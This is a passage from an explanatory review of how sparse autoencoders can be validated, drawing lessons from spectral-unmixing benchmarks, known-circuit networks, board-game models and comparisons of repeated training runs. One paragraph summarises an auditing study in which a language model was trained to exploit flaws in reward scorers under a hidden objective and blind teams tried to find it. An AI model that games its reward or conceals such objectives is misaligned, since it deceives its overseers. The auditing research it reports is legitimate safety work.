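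One person should generate the data and another should train the SAEs without knowing the true width, L0 or type of change, so that the second person has to choose the SAEs' settings as they would for a real model. This is another form of the rule about separate meshes.

The test would be most useful if it compared recovery with quantities that researchers can measure on a real model, such as explained variance or the average cosine between decoder directions. If one of these quantities changes whenever recovery collapses, researchers could use it as a warning sign. If none does, the SAE can fail undetected, much as the linear unmixing method did on the bilinear image.

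Chanin and Garriga-Alonso already plan to add curved features and a softer form of competition between siblings. They also suggest training SAEs on synthetic data from rival theories of how models represent concepts, and checking which data best reproduces the training behavior seen on a real model. The synthetic test would then provide evidence about the language model as well as the SAE.

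## Test on real mixtures whose composition is known

Synthetic data follows rules its author wrote down, which real light and real networks may not follow. A more realistic test uses measurements of real mixtures whose composition the researcher knows from another source.

Remote sensing has few real mixtures whose composition is known. A pixel in Jasper Ridge, one of the standard test images, is 20 metres across. To find its true abundances, someone would have had to map every tree, road and patch of bare soil inside it at about the time of the flight, and align the map with the image to within a fraction of a pixel. Nobody did this for Jasper Ridge, yet researchers routinely report abundance errors for it.

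### Where the reference answers come from

Researchers often take their reference answers for Jasper Ridge, Samson, Urban and Cuprite from Zhu, who explains how to produce them. Zhu begins by choosing the endmembers, either from pixels that look pure or, for Cuprite, from a library of mineral spectra. The abundances are harder, because nobody can tell by eye whether a pixel is 30% or 40% grass. Zhu therefore computes them, holding the endmembers fixed and solving

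$$\min_{\mathbf{a}} \Big\|\mathbf{x} - \sum_{k=1}^{r} a_k\mathbf{e}_k\Big\|_2^2 \quad \text{with} \quad a_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{r} a_k = 1.$$

This is unmixing with the endmembers given. Zhu also suggests running the best existing unmixing methods with the endmembers held fixed. To check the result, Zhu compares it by eye with figures in earlier papers, considers whether it makes sense for the scene, and clicks on pixels to see whether similar spectra have similar abundances. If something looks wrong, Zhu changes the endmembers, the algorithm or its settings and tries again.

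The reference abundances are therefore the output of an unmixing algorithm that a person has approved. If a new method has an error of 0.05 on Jasper Ridge, that is its disagreement with an earlier unmixing, not with the actual composition of the ground. The person does provide some independent check, because they chose the endmembers and would reject a map that put trees in the middle of a lake. A very large error on these images therefore probably does indicate a bad method, but a small difference in error between two good methods means little.

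The reference answers can even penalise a better method. Suppose a pixel is entirely grass but lies in shade, so it reflects half as much light as the grass endmember. If the asphalt in the scene reflects almost no light, Zhu's calculation would make the pixel half grass and half asphalt. A method that allowed for shade and returned 100% grass would be scored as wrong by 50 percentage points, while one that ignored shade would get a perfect score. Although the image is real, this is close to the inverse crime, because the reference answers assume the same mixing model as many of the algorithms under test.

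Cerra, Pato and colleagues (2021) go further in *DLR HySU*, stating that Urban, Jasper Ridge and Samson have no ground truth at all. Nobody took measurements on site or validated the mixture in any pixel, and the images contain materials outside the few labelled classes. Cuprite's library spectra come from real minerals, but Zhu acknowledges that a material's spectrum can vary considerably with the sensor and recording conditions. A method that recovered a mineral's spectrum exactly as the aircraft recorded it could therefore still appear inaccurate when compared with the library spectrum.

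Many researchers who check their maps don't check the reference data. Cavalli's systematic review, *Spatial Validation of Spectral Unmixing Results*, covers 454 papers whose results were validated spatially. In only 45% did the researchers create reference maps of the fraction of each material in each pixel. In 81%, they did not validate the reference data against other data, and in 94% they did not address errors from misalignment or resampling the reference map to the image's pixels. Those who worked with hyperspectral images relied mainly on existing reference maps, so a mistake in one map can affect many papers.

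The neglected alignment errors can be large. In a case study of Venice, Cavalli (2022) found that the average total error rose from 1.32 to 1.97 when the comparison used reference abundance maps, and attributed the increase to misalignment and resampling. A researcher who ignored these problems would have blamed the unmixing method for errors in the reference.

### Mixtures made in the laboratory

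Zhao and colleagues avoided these problems by making the mixtures themselves. They printed checkerboards in magenta, yellow and cyan, with squares about 0.2 mm wide, and imaged them with a camera whose pixels each spanned 0.86 mm of the board. Each pixel blended roughly 20 squares, and the abundances were known from the printed pattern. With the true endmembers supplied, constrained least squares had errors between 0.016 and 0.080 on the ten boards. The largest error was on a board with equal areas of magenta and yellow, which were estimated at 60% and 40%.

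They also mixed coloured quartz sands, with grains about 0.3 mm across, in known proportions. As expected, the linear model failed on such fine grains. The table compares the linear model with K-Hype, an algorithm that adds a flexible nonlinear term, and with Hapke's model, which describes the physics of light in a mixture of particles.

| True mixture of sands | Linear estimate | K-Hype estimate | Hapke estimate |
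|---|---|---|---|
| White, in equal parts of red, green, blue and white: 25% | 2% | 22% | 33% |
| White, with blue: 70% | 42% | 34% | 77% |
| Red, with green: 70% | 76% | 70% | 71% |

The linear method detected almost none of the white sand in the four-colour mixture. K-Hype corrected most of that error but did worse than the linear method on the mixture of blue and white, so a more flexible model did not reliably give better estimates. The average for the red and green mixture is also slightly misleading, because Hapke's estimates varied more from pixel to pixel, with an error of 0.100 compared with 0.033 for K-Hype. The researchers could tell which estimates were accurate only because they knew the true proportions.

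The printed boards were less useful for testing whether an algorithm can find the endmembers. Zhao and colleagues ran five algorithms on each board separately, and all had average errors between about 10 and 21 degrees, including the three that do not need pure pixels. Every pixel on a board has nearly the same composition, so the pixels form a small cloud instead of filling out the triangle whose corners are the endmembers, and no algorithm could reliably infer the corners from that cloud. A test set therefore needs mixtures of known composition that vary enough to determine the components.

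### The Checkerboard sample

Haijen, Koirala and colleagues (2025) designed a sample with that variety for *A Benchmark Linear Unmixing Dataset with Spectral Variability and Ground Truth*. They printed 42 squares, each two millimetres wide, on white paper. Seven were a solid colour, and the other 35 consisted of four smaller squares in red, blue, yellow or black. Those 35 covered all 31 possible mixtures in quarters, with four repeats. The team scanned the sheet seven times, raising the lamps by two centimetres each time, which changed the brightness and angle of the light.

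The camera could resolve the smaller squares, and the researchers averaged 400 camera pixels from each printed square to get one spectrum. Much of the mixing therefore happened during the averaging, which makes it almost exactly linear. Checkerboard is a good test of how methods handle changes in lighting, but not much of a test of how they handle light that bounces between materials. The researchers left out black because it reflected so little light that it caused numerical problems. That left 42 pure and 98 mixed spectra.

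They first tested whether algorithms could find the three endmembers. Vertex component analysis relies on pure samples, while the other three algorithms fit a small simplex around the data. The table gives the average angle between the true and estimated endmembers.

| Data | Vertex component analysis | SISAL | RMVE | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw spectra | 0.43° | 52.3° | 65.7° | 36.7° |
| Brightness removed | 0.94° | 1.25° | 0.72° | 0.97° |
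| Brightness and pure spectra removed | 5.78° | 2.48° | 2.56° | 2.68° |

The simplex methods failed on the raw spectra because changes in brightness stretch the triangle into a cone, whose tip at zero looks like another corner. Dividing each spectrum by a weighted sum of its bands removes these changes and restores the triangle. Vertex component analysis already includes such a step. Without the pure spectra, its error grew sixfold, because the most extreme remaining spectra were at most 75% pure. The simplex methods also got worse, but their errors stayed below three degrees. An analyst who had tested only on data with pure samples would have chosen the wrong algorithm for data without them.

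In the second experiment, Haijen and colleagues supplied the endmembers and used each model to estimate the abundances. They deliberately took the endmembers from three different lighting set-ups so that their relative brightness would be wrong, as it might be in a spectral library. The models differ mainly in how they allow brightness to vary.

| Model | What can vary | Reconstruction error | Abundance error |
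|---|---|---|---|
| LMM | Nothing | 7.15° | 0.3243 |
| SLMM | One brightness factor per measurement | 1.1530° | 0.2298 |
| 2LMM-IP | One factor per measurement and one per material | 1.1496° | 0.0668 |
| ELMM | One factor per material in every measurement, plus small changes to the spectra | 0.0028° | 0.2365 |

ELMM reproduced the measured spectra almost perfectly, with an error about 400 times smaller than that of 2LMM-IP, but its abundance error was three and a half times as large. Always guessing one third of each colour would give an abundance error of about 0.24 on these mixtures, and ELMM did no better than that.

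The reason is that ELMM has too much freedom. For 98 measurements of three colours it has 294 brightness factors, while 2LMM-IP has 101. ELMM can also alter the spectra, so it can compensate for a wrong abundance by adjusting either the brightness factors or the spectra. Reconstruction error also barely distinguishes SLMM from 2LMM-IP. Their reconstruction errors differ by less than 0.004 degrees, but one has more than three times the abundance error of the other.

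The researchers developed 2LMM-IP themselves and set up this experiment to reproduce the problem it was designed for. When SISAL estimated the endmembers instead, 2LMM-IP and SLMM both had an abundance error of 0.1289. The experiment is therefore limited evidence that 2LMM-IP is the best method, but much stronger evidence against ranking methods by reconstruction error, because ELMM again reconstructed better than both but had a far worse abundance error, 0.3518.

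SAE researchers face the same temptation, since they can always measure reconstruction but seldom anything else. An SAE with a larger dictionary or a higher L0 has more freedom to compensate for wrong features. Checkerboard is evidence from real measurements that this freedom can nearly eliminate reconstruction error while leaving the estimated amounts no better than a guess.

### Targets on a football field

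Laboratory samples lack the atmosphere, distance and untidiness of a real scene. Cerra, Pato and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) therefore laid out squares of bitumen, red-painted metal and blue, red and green fabric on a football field. The squares were 3 m, 2 m, 1 m, 50 cm and 25 cm wide. An aircraft imaged them from one kilometre up, while a team on the ground measured their spectra. Each pixel in the final image was 70 cm wide, so the largest squares contained some pure pixels, and the smallest filled about an eighth of a pixel.

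The researchers knew the area of every square, but not the exact composition of every pixel. They added up a material's abundances around a square, multiplied the total by the area of a pixel, and compared the result with the area they had measured on the ground. This tests the estimates against a physical measurement, although an overestimate in one pixel can cancel an underestimate in another. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true area.

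| Method | 3 m | 2 m | 1 m | 50 cm | 25 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True endmembers, non-negative abundances | 3.6% | 3.4% | 9.7% | 23% | 22% |
| True endmembers, non-negative abundances that sum to one | 2.3% | 2.4% | 7.9% | 20% | 114% |
| Endmembers estimated from the image, non-negative abundances | 5.4% | 5.4% | 16% | 31% | 237% |

The 114% error comes almost entirely from the green fabric, whose spectrum resembles that of the surrounding grass. The fabric's estimated area was more than six times its true area. For the other four materials, the average error was 13%, compared with 20% without the sum-to-one rule. The rule therefore helped except when a weak component resembled something in the background. The equivalent for an SAE would be a faint feature whose direction is close to that of a very common one, and an average score over all features would hide that failure.

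Cerra and colleagues also tried dictionary learning, the family of methods to which SAEs belong. It found some of the most accurate endmember directions, but its abundance estimates were so poor that the researchers left them out of their results. They attribute this to the software, which scaled every spectrum to unit length and so lost the differences in brightness between materials. SAE developers also scale their decoder directions to unit length. The football field results show that a direction can be accurate even when its coefficient is not a usable measure of amount.

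The researchers also used the field to test methods for counting components. In the part of the image with only the five materials and grass, HySime estimated 20 components, while the Harsanyi–Farrand–Chang test estimated seven. When the researchers kept only the 208 pixels around the largest squares, HySime's estimate rose to 46, probably because that was too few pixels to estimate the noise.

In 2026, Cerra, Pato and Carmona returned to the same data in *Abundance Estimation Methods in Spectral Unmixing for Real Data*, first adding artificial noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB or less, every method made large errors, especially on the small squares, but by 25 dB the methods were similarly accurate. The pessimistic estimate of 7 dB for an SAE's residual is well inside the range where every method made large errors on the football field.

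They then added 12 spectra of non-target materials to the six in the library and limited how many spectra could be used in each pixel. With a limit of one, the average area error was 51%, and the smallest squares disappeared because the grass spectrum fit their pixels best. With a limit of six, the error fell to 16%, compared with 20% without any limit.

A sparsity limit can therefore improve the estimated amounts on real data, but one that is too strict removes the weakest components first. This agrees with evidence from synthetic data that setting L0 too low does more harm than setting it slightly too high. The researchers did not try limits between six and 18, so six may not be the best value, even though it equals the number of materials present.

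### Networks that contain a known circuit

Researchers can also build neural networks whose contents they partly know. Depending on the test, they may know how the model behaves, which variables it computes, or the direction along which it represents a variable. They can check a decoder direction directly only against a known direction.

Tracr translates short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The researcher then knows the network's circuit, meaning the components that carry out the computation and how they connect. But most of the weights and activations are zero, and no features are in superposition, so an SAE would have nothing difficult to separate.

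Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made such networks more realistic in *InterpBench*. They trained new transformers to carry out the same computations as the Tracr versions, and assigned each step to a particular attention head or MLP, the two main kinds of component in a transformer. During training, they repeatedly replaced a component's activation with its activation on another input. The output had to change exactly as it would in the original program if the component was part of the circuit, and stay the same if it was not. Without the second requirement, a network could meet the first while doing part of the computation outside the circuit.

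The collection contains 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a circuit that researchers had previously found in a language model. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare five methods for discovering circuits. Because they knew the correct answers, they could show that one method, ACDC, was better than a competing method, which earlier comparisons had left unclear.

They did not test SAEs, because each network performs only one task and has too few features to need superposition. Their networks would also provide only part of the ground truth, because the researcher knows the value of each variable and the component that computes it, but the training does not specify a direction within that component. An SAE feature could therefore be scored on whether it tracks the variable, as an abundance map can be scored against known areas, but not on its angle to a true direction.

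### Models that play board games

Game-playing models have many more features, and the list of moves determines the true state of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced a model trained on the moves of Othello games, with no information about the rules or the board. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on this model and more than 500 on a similar chess model. The chess model had learned from 16 million human games and made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

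For chess, the researchers defined 768 basic properties, one for each of the 12 types of piece on each of the 64 squares. An example is "there is a white knight on f3". They added strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned. They then scored each SAE in two ways:

- Coverage takes the SAE feature that best detects each property, measured by its F1 score, and averages these scores over all the properties.
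- Board reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find features that are at least 95% precise for some property. It then predicts the positions in another 1,000 games from those features and scores the predicted boards.

Coverage needs a baseline because a feature that is always active can score well without carrying any information. If a property holds in a fraction $p$ of positions, such a feature has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. For example, if a white rook stood on a1 in 80% of positions, the feature would score 0.89 for that property. Board reconstruction is less vulnerable because it requires 95% precision, which this feature would not reach.

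Karvonen and colleagues found features for individual pieces, threats and pins, along with many that only reflected surface details of the text. The scores they used also differed between training methods. One new method, which gradually strengthens the preference for sparsity during training, did better than the standard one. On both the old and the new measures, it matched a type of SAE that takes more compute to train.

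The researchers know the state of the board but have to infer that the model represents it. The evidence is good, because the model makes legal moves and linear probes can recover the board state from its activations. But the model may divide up the board differently from how a person would. For example, it might represent a common group of pieces with one feature, which would lower the coverage score. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on researchers' preconceptions. Urban has the same problem, since the results of a method that separates two kinds of roof won't match a reference that has only one.

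Results from board games may not carry over to language. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that features in an Othello model are active far more often than features in language models, particularly as the board fills up. In some of the Othello model's later layers, the average number of active features came close to 128, the number of dimensions. These activations are hardly sparse, so a sparse autoencoder could fail on them and still work on a language model.

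### Known variables in a language model

In an ordinary language model, researchers can choose a narrow task and label the variables that matter for it. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) does this for GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The study uses the labels to build a supervised dictionary of features, then compares SAEs with it.

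The supervised features approximated the activations well and gave good control over the model's answers. The SAEs also contained interpretable features for the task, but these controlled the model less effectively. Some important concepts were missing because slightly stronger ones had overshadowed them, much as grass overshadowed the smallest squares of fabric. Other concepts with only two values had split into many smaller features.

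*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) makes a similar comparison, using concepts that pair a word with its role in the sentence, such as "actor" as the subject. Supervised and TopK SAEs both reconstructed the activations well, but the TopK features were worse at distinguishing sentences that contained a concept from those that did not. The paper notes that this is expected, because the TopK SAEs were trained without concept labels.

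In both studies, the researchers know the variables because they wrote or labelled the sentences. The supervised directions are only estimates, like endmembers that an analyst picks from an image. But they are better references than Zhu's abundances in one respect, because researchers can change an activation along a supervised direction and see whether the model's answer changes as predicted. If an SAE feature differs from a supervised direction that passes this test, the error is probably in the SAE, although the model may use a different set of variables that controls the answer equally well.

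Other researchers plant a behaviour instead of labelling variables. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in the systems that score chatbots' answers during training. Four teams who did not know about this objective then investigated the model. Three discovered the objective, using methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke the behaviour and searches of the training data.

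An audit of this kind tests whether an investigator can find a problem that is really there, which is what safety researchers most want to know. It is weaker evidence about individual features. Marks and colleagues knew the objective but not how the network represented it, so they could not score the accuracy of a feature's direction. A feature can also help an auditor reach the right answer even if it mixes several concepts.

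### Planting a known direction

The football field suggests a more direct test, in which a researcher adds a known direction to the activations of a real model. The researcher would choose a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of unit length and a set of inputs, and replace each of their activations $\mathbf{h}$ with

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}.$$

The researcher would then train one SAE on the altered activations and another on the originals. If the first SAE had a feature close to $\mathbf{v}$ and the second did not, the first would have found the planted direction. The researcher could also check whether the feature was active on the right inputs and whether its coefficient followed the strength $\alpha$. It is unclear whether anyone has run this test on an SAE.

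The strength of the planted directions should vary, as the squares on the football field did. Cerra and colleagues also hid three smaller targets around the field. Their abundance maps revealed the two 50 cm squares of fabric but not a 25 cm piece of metal, which gives a rough limit on what the method could detect. A researcher could similarly look for the weakest and rarest planted direction that an SAE still recovers.

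A realistic strength for a planted direction may be small. If an SAE with 73,728 features explains 80% of the activations' squared length, each feature accounts for about 0.001% on average. A planted direction that is present on 1% of tokens would match that average if it supplied about 0.1% of the squared length of those tokens' activations. A much stronger direction would be easier to find than a typical feature, so recovering it would be a weaker test of the SAE.

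A random direction in 2,304 dimensions is nearly at right angles to almost every other direction, so it would be easy to detect, like red metal on grass. To cover harder cases, like green fabric on grass, the test should also include directions with a cosine of, say, 0.5 to a common feature, and planted features that usually occur together with an existing one.

In such a test, the researcher would know the exact amount of the planted direction in every activation, whereas the football field gives only a total for each patch. The weakness is that the model did not compute this direction and has not learned to use it. If an SAE failed to find it, we would know that the SAE can miss a direction present in real activations, but an SAE that found it might still miss features that the model forms in a more complicated way.

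The training method of Gupta and colleagues might remove that weakness. A researcher could assign a variable to a chosen direction instead of a whole component, and during training swap only the part of the activation that lies along that direction. The network would then have to use a direction that the researcher knows. It would also have to learn many tasks at once, since a network with only a few variables would again not need superposition.

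## Repeat the fit and see what comes back

A researcher who has no mixtures of known composition can refit the model and check whether the same components reappear. Chemists do this routinely and in several ways, because what a repeat can reveal depends on what they change between fits. In studies of SAEs, researchers have mostly changed only the random starting weights.

### What chemists change between fits

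To study organic matter in water, chemists shine light of many wavelengths on each sample and record the wavelengths that it emits. Each sample gives a whole table of intensities, and parallel factor analysis (PARAFAC) fits all the tables together:

$$x_{ijk} = \sum_{f=1}^{F} a_{if}\,b_{jf}\,c_{kf} + e_{ijk}.$$

Here $a_{if}$ is the amount of component $f$ in sample $i$, while $b$ and $c$ hold the component's emission and excitation spectra. Under mild conditions the solution is unique apart from order and scale, because a blend of two components is generally no longer one emission spectrum multiplied by one excitation spectrum. Rotational ambiguity is therefore not the main worry. The analyst may still have chosen too many components, or a few odd samples may have produced one of them, and split-half analysis looks for both problems:

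1. Divide the samples at random into two halves.
2. Fit PARAFAC to each half separately, with the same number of components.
3. Pair the components and compare their spectra. The usual score, Tucker's congruence coefficient, is the cosine similarity, and analysts often require at least 0.95.
4. If a component has no counterpart, try fewer components or look for unusual samples.

Analysts can also cut the samples into quarters and recombine them into three different pairs of halves, so that the result doesn't depend on a single split. Two spectra with a cosine of 0.95 are still about 18 degrees apart, and different substances can have spectra closer together than that, so it helps to compare the curves by eye as well.

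Positive matrix factorization, the method for tracing air pollution to its sources, lacks this uniqueness. *Methods for estimating uncertainty in factor analytic solutions* (Paatero, Eberly and colleagues, 2014) describes three error estimates, built into the US Environmental Protection Agency's software, that cover random error and rotational ambiguity. One of them, the bootstrap, draws measurements at random, with replacement, to make a new data set of the original size. The software then refits the model and matches each new factor to the original factor it most resembles. An original factor that often fails to reappear is unreliable.

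Displacement keeps the data fixed and moves one entry of a factor's profile up or down, refitting everything else, until the error $Q$ has risen by a set amount. The stopping points in the two directions give an interval for that entry. The third method combines the other two. ESAT, a software package for the same kind of analysis, does this by running displacement on every bootstrap data set. Paatero and colleagues found that the three methods complement each other.

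A common curve resolution algorithm starts from a guess at the spectra, solves for the concentrations, uses those to improve the spectra, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Chemists can run it from many random guesses and see how much the answers vary. *Hazards of using multivariate curve resolution for processing first-order spectral data* compares these fits with the ranges that N-BANDS computes. The comparison is useful because restarts find only the solutions that the algorithm happens to reach, while N-BANDS searches for the extremes.

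| Routine | What changes between fits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Split-half | The samples | An error that both halves share |
| Bootstrap | How often each sample counts | Solutions that the algorithm never chooses |
| Displacement | One entry of one profile, moved deliberately | The effect of having different samples |
| Random restarts | The starting guess | Equally good solutions that the algorithm never reaches |

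In the earlier example of materials A and B, no sample was more than 80% pure. Suppose there are 100 noiseless samples, including five with 80% A and five with 80% B, and the algorithm finds the smallest range that contains them all. It will treat the 80% samples as pure. Two halves of the data will nearly always give the same answer, since each will usually contain some of the extreme samples. A bootstrap data set misses all five samples richest in A only 0.6% of the time. Restarts also give the same answer. All three checks would show excellent agreement on an abundance that is wrong by 20 percentage points.

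Displacement would reveal the problem. The fit puts the first entry of A's spectrum at 0.74, but the analyst can raise it to 1.00 without increasing the error, so the resulting interval contains the true value of 0.90. The bootstrap interval always misses that value, because no resample contains anything purer than the original data.

### SAEs that differ only in their starting weights

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on the same activations of Pythia-160M, in the same order, starting from different random weights. By their definition, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. A pair of SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

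Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend better than one that falls to zero, so some features would probably stay unmatched even with more runs. Many of the unmatched features had explanations that predicted their activity well, so a good explanation doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear in another run.

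Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M and found an average cosine of about 0.80 between matched features. Agreement rose sharply with frequency, from an average of 0.51 for features active no more than about twice in a million tokens to 0.96 for the most common ones. A language model rated the similarity of matched features' explanations at 8.3 out of 10 when the cosine was above 0.58, but 1.7 when it was near 0.1.

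The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an average cosine of 0.80 and a 42% share of strict matches measure different things. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so their figure is evidence of what careful tuning can achieve. Paulo and Belrose's figure is closer to what a user of an ordinary SAE should expect.

Song and colleagues want developers to report agreement between runs routinely, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They argue that people spend a great deal of effort naming features and must start again if the next SAE has different ones. They also point out that anyone who steers a model or removes knowledge from it already assumes that the chosen feature is stable. Some researchers reply that SAE features are only a convenient description, and that a single run is enough for exploratory work. Song and colleagues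 accept this for exploration but not for claims about causes or safety, which seems a reasonable distinction.

Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) mention in *Ablating Archetypes* that the findings may conflict because the SAEs differ in how many features never activate. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE did have many very rare features, which lowered its average stability. Comparisons of architectures should therefore state whether they count features that rarely or never activate.

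Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, and Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from one run which features would come back in others. Their score uses six statistics, including how often a feature is active and how close it lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature from a TopK SAE with an L0 of 64, the score ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. Activation frequency alone did so 61% of the time. The score is good enough for choosing which features to put through a test that takes more compute, but not for replacing that test.

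### 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured a rate for each feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features and an L0 of 64, on the same activations from GPT-2. For every feature $i$ of one SAE they counted the number $X_i$ of other SAEs that contained a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The reappearance rate is

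$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95}.$$

The average was about 0.75. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they came back in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, coming back in 5% or fewer. This count is much like the bootstrap count for pollution factors, except that the starting weights change instead of the data.

To test how much each group contributes, Gerasimov and colleagues then set the coefficients of randomly chosen stable features to zero and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. They did the same with four times as many unstable features, because unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%). By these averages, the removed unstable features were together active about 1.6 times as often as the stable ones, so removing them should have done more damage, but it did much less to both the reconstruction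 and the predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

The unstable features still had structure as a group. They were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, with an effective rank of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620. (Effective rank counts directions but gives less weight to those the group barely uses.) The main directions of one SAE's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of another. So individual features changed from run to run, but together they spanned roughly the same space.

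This evidence is weaker than the phrase "reproducible subspace" might suggest, because the subspace is large. A random direction has about 60% of its squared length inside a 460-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space, so two subspaces of that size would overlap heavily by chance. A second test is more convincing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their directions, and it worked almost as well on another SAE, with an F1 of about 0.7. Calling every feature unstable would have scored about 0.2.

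They also showed in a synthetic test that shared subspaces can cause this pattern. They placed 80 features in general positions in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but recovered the features in the plane only about 25% of the time. That is no better than chance, since even one random direction in a plane would lie within 45.6 degrees of a given direction in it a quarter of the time.

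The share of unstable features fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. A ReLU SAE with a similar L0 had only 0.3% unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

### Reconstruction settles before the features do

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B. A shared feature must meet Paulo and Belrose's full rule, while an agreed counterpart requires only that the feature's encoder and decoder be matched to the same reference feature.

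| Training tokens | BatchTopK: agreed counterpart | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction levelled off much earlier. One measure of reconstruction gives the model's own predictions a score of 1 and its predictions without the layer's activations a score of 0. The BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored on average only 0.007 below the reference SAE, which had seen a hundred times as much data, but they shared hardly any of its features. Stopping training when reconstruction stops improving would therefore be far too early for work that relies on individual features.

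The percentages have no upper limit to be compared with. That limit would be below 100%, because even two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens would not match perfectly. The percentages may also be too high, because some of the "agreed counterparts" may be left over from shared starting weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same index number in both SAEs. This would almost never happen by chance in dictionaries of 16,384 features or more, so the runs probably started from the same weights. One of those pairs had an average cosine below 0.2. Both of its features responded to mathematical text, but one centred on the word "average" and the other on notation and formatting.

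Brzozowski and Chung measured how much starting from the same dictionary can increase agreement between runs. On Pythia-160M, two ordinary TopK SAEs that started from different random dictionaries ended with an average cosine of 0.80 between matched features. With the same data and training objective, two that started from the same dictionary reached 0.89. Brzozowski and Chung mainly criticized archetypal SAEs, a proposed fix for instability, because all the runs had started from identical dictionaries. They recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training, because agreement is evidence only if the runs started apart and then converged.

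The problem also affects public SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, and they suspect that this helped other researchers match features between layers. Even studies that vary the starting weights usually train each SAE on the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think makes features easier to match. None of these studies trained SAEs from different starting weights on separate halves of the text, as a split-half analysis would.

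### Whether matched features do the same job

Features with similar directions can still be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared how matched features affect an image model's output. Li removed a feature from one layer, recorded the change in output, and did the same with the feature's match from another SAE. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

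Between 12% and 70% of the matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features, so chance does not explain the passes. But anyone who edits a model with a feature from one SAE cannot assume that the matching feature from another SAE would have the same effect.

Li also calculated the difference at the layer itself, before the rest of the model has processed it:

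$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even if both features are active on the same inputs in the same proportions ($\rho = 1$), the smallest possible error is $1 - c^2$. A pair with a cosine of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51. An error below 0.25 requires a cosine of at least 0.87, an angle of 30 degrees or less. The usual threshold of 0.7 is therefore too loose to show that one feature can replace another.

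### Whether this is rotational ambiguity

Gerasimov and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between runs to different choices of axes within the same space, which would make it rotational ambiguity. The 8% of features that stayed unstable after 10 billion tokens fit this explanation, because more data can't determine the axes when the constraints allow more than one choice.

Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded parts of the dictionary were more likely than isolated ones to come back when the fit was repeated. They had expected the opposite, since crowded features should have more room to rotate. A crowded region offers more chances of a close match, but that does not fully explain the result. The activations of matched features had a typical correlation of 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, compared with 0.87 in the most isolated tenth.

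Some disagreement comes from training instead. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the many local optima of the SAE objective, which may not all fit equally well. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a procedure that optimises the coefficients separately for every input. Averaged over four language and vision models, the cosine between matched features from different runs rose to 0.84, about 18% higher than the average for six types of SAE. A better optimiser cannot remove a true ambiguity, so this suggests that ordinary training adds some disagreement. However, the new method also penalises similar features for being active together, and this extra constraint could explain part of the increase.

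Runs can also disagree because a dictionary has room for only some of the model's features. Two geologists who may each list only five of a region's twenty minerals will probably give different lists, even if both identify every mineral correctly. The test that Leask and colleagues used on SAEs of different sizes could distinguish this case from rotation. If inserting an unstable feature from one run into the SAE from another lowers the second SAE's reconstruction error, the second SAE lacked that information. If not, it probably already represented the information along other axes.

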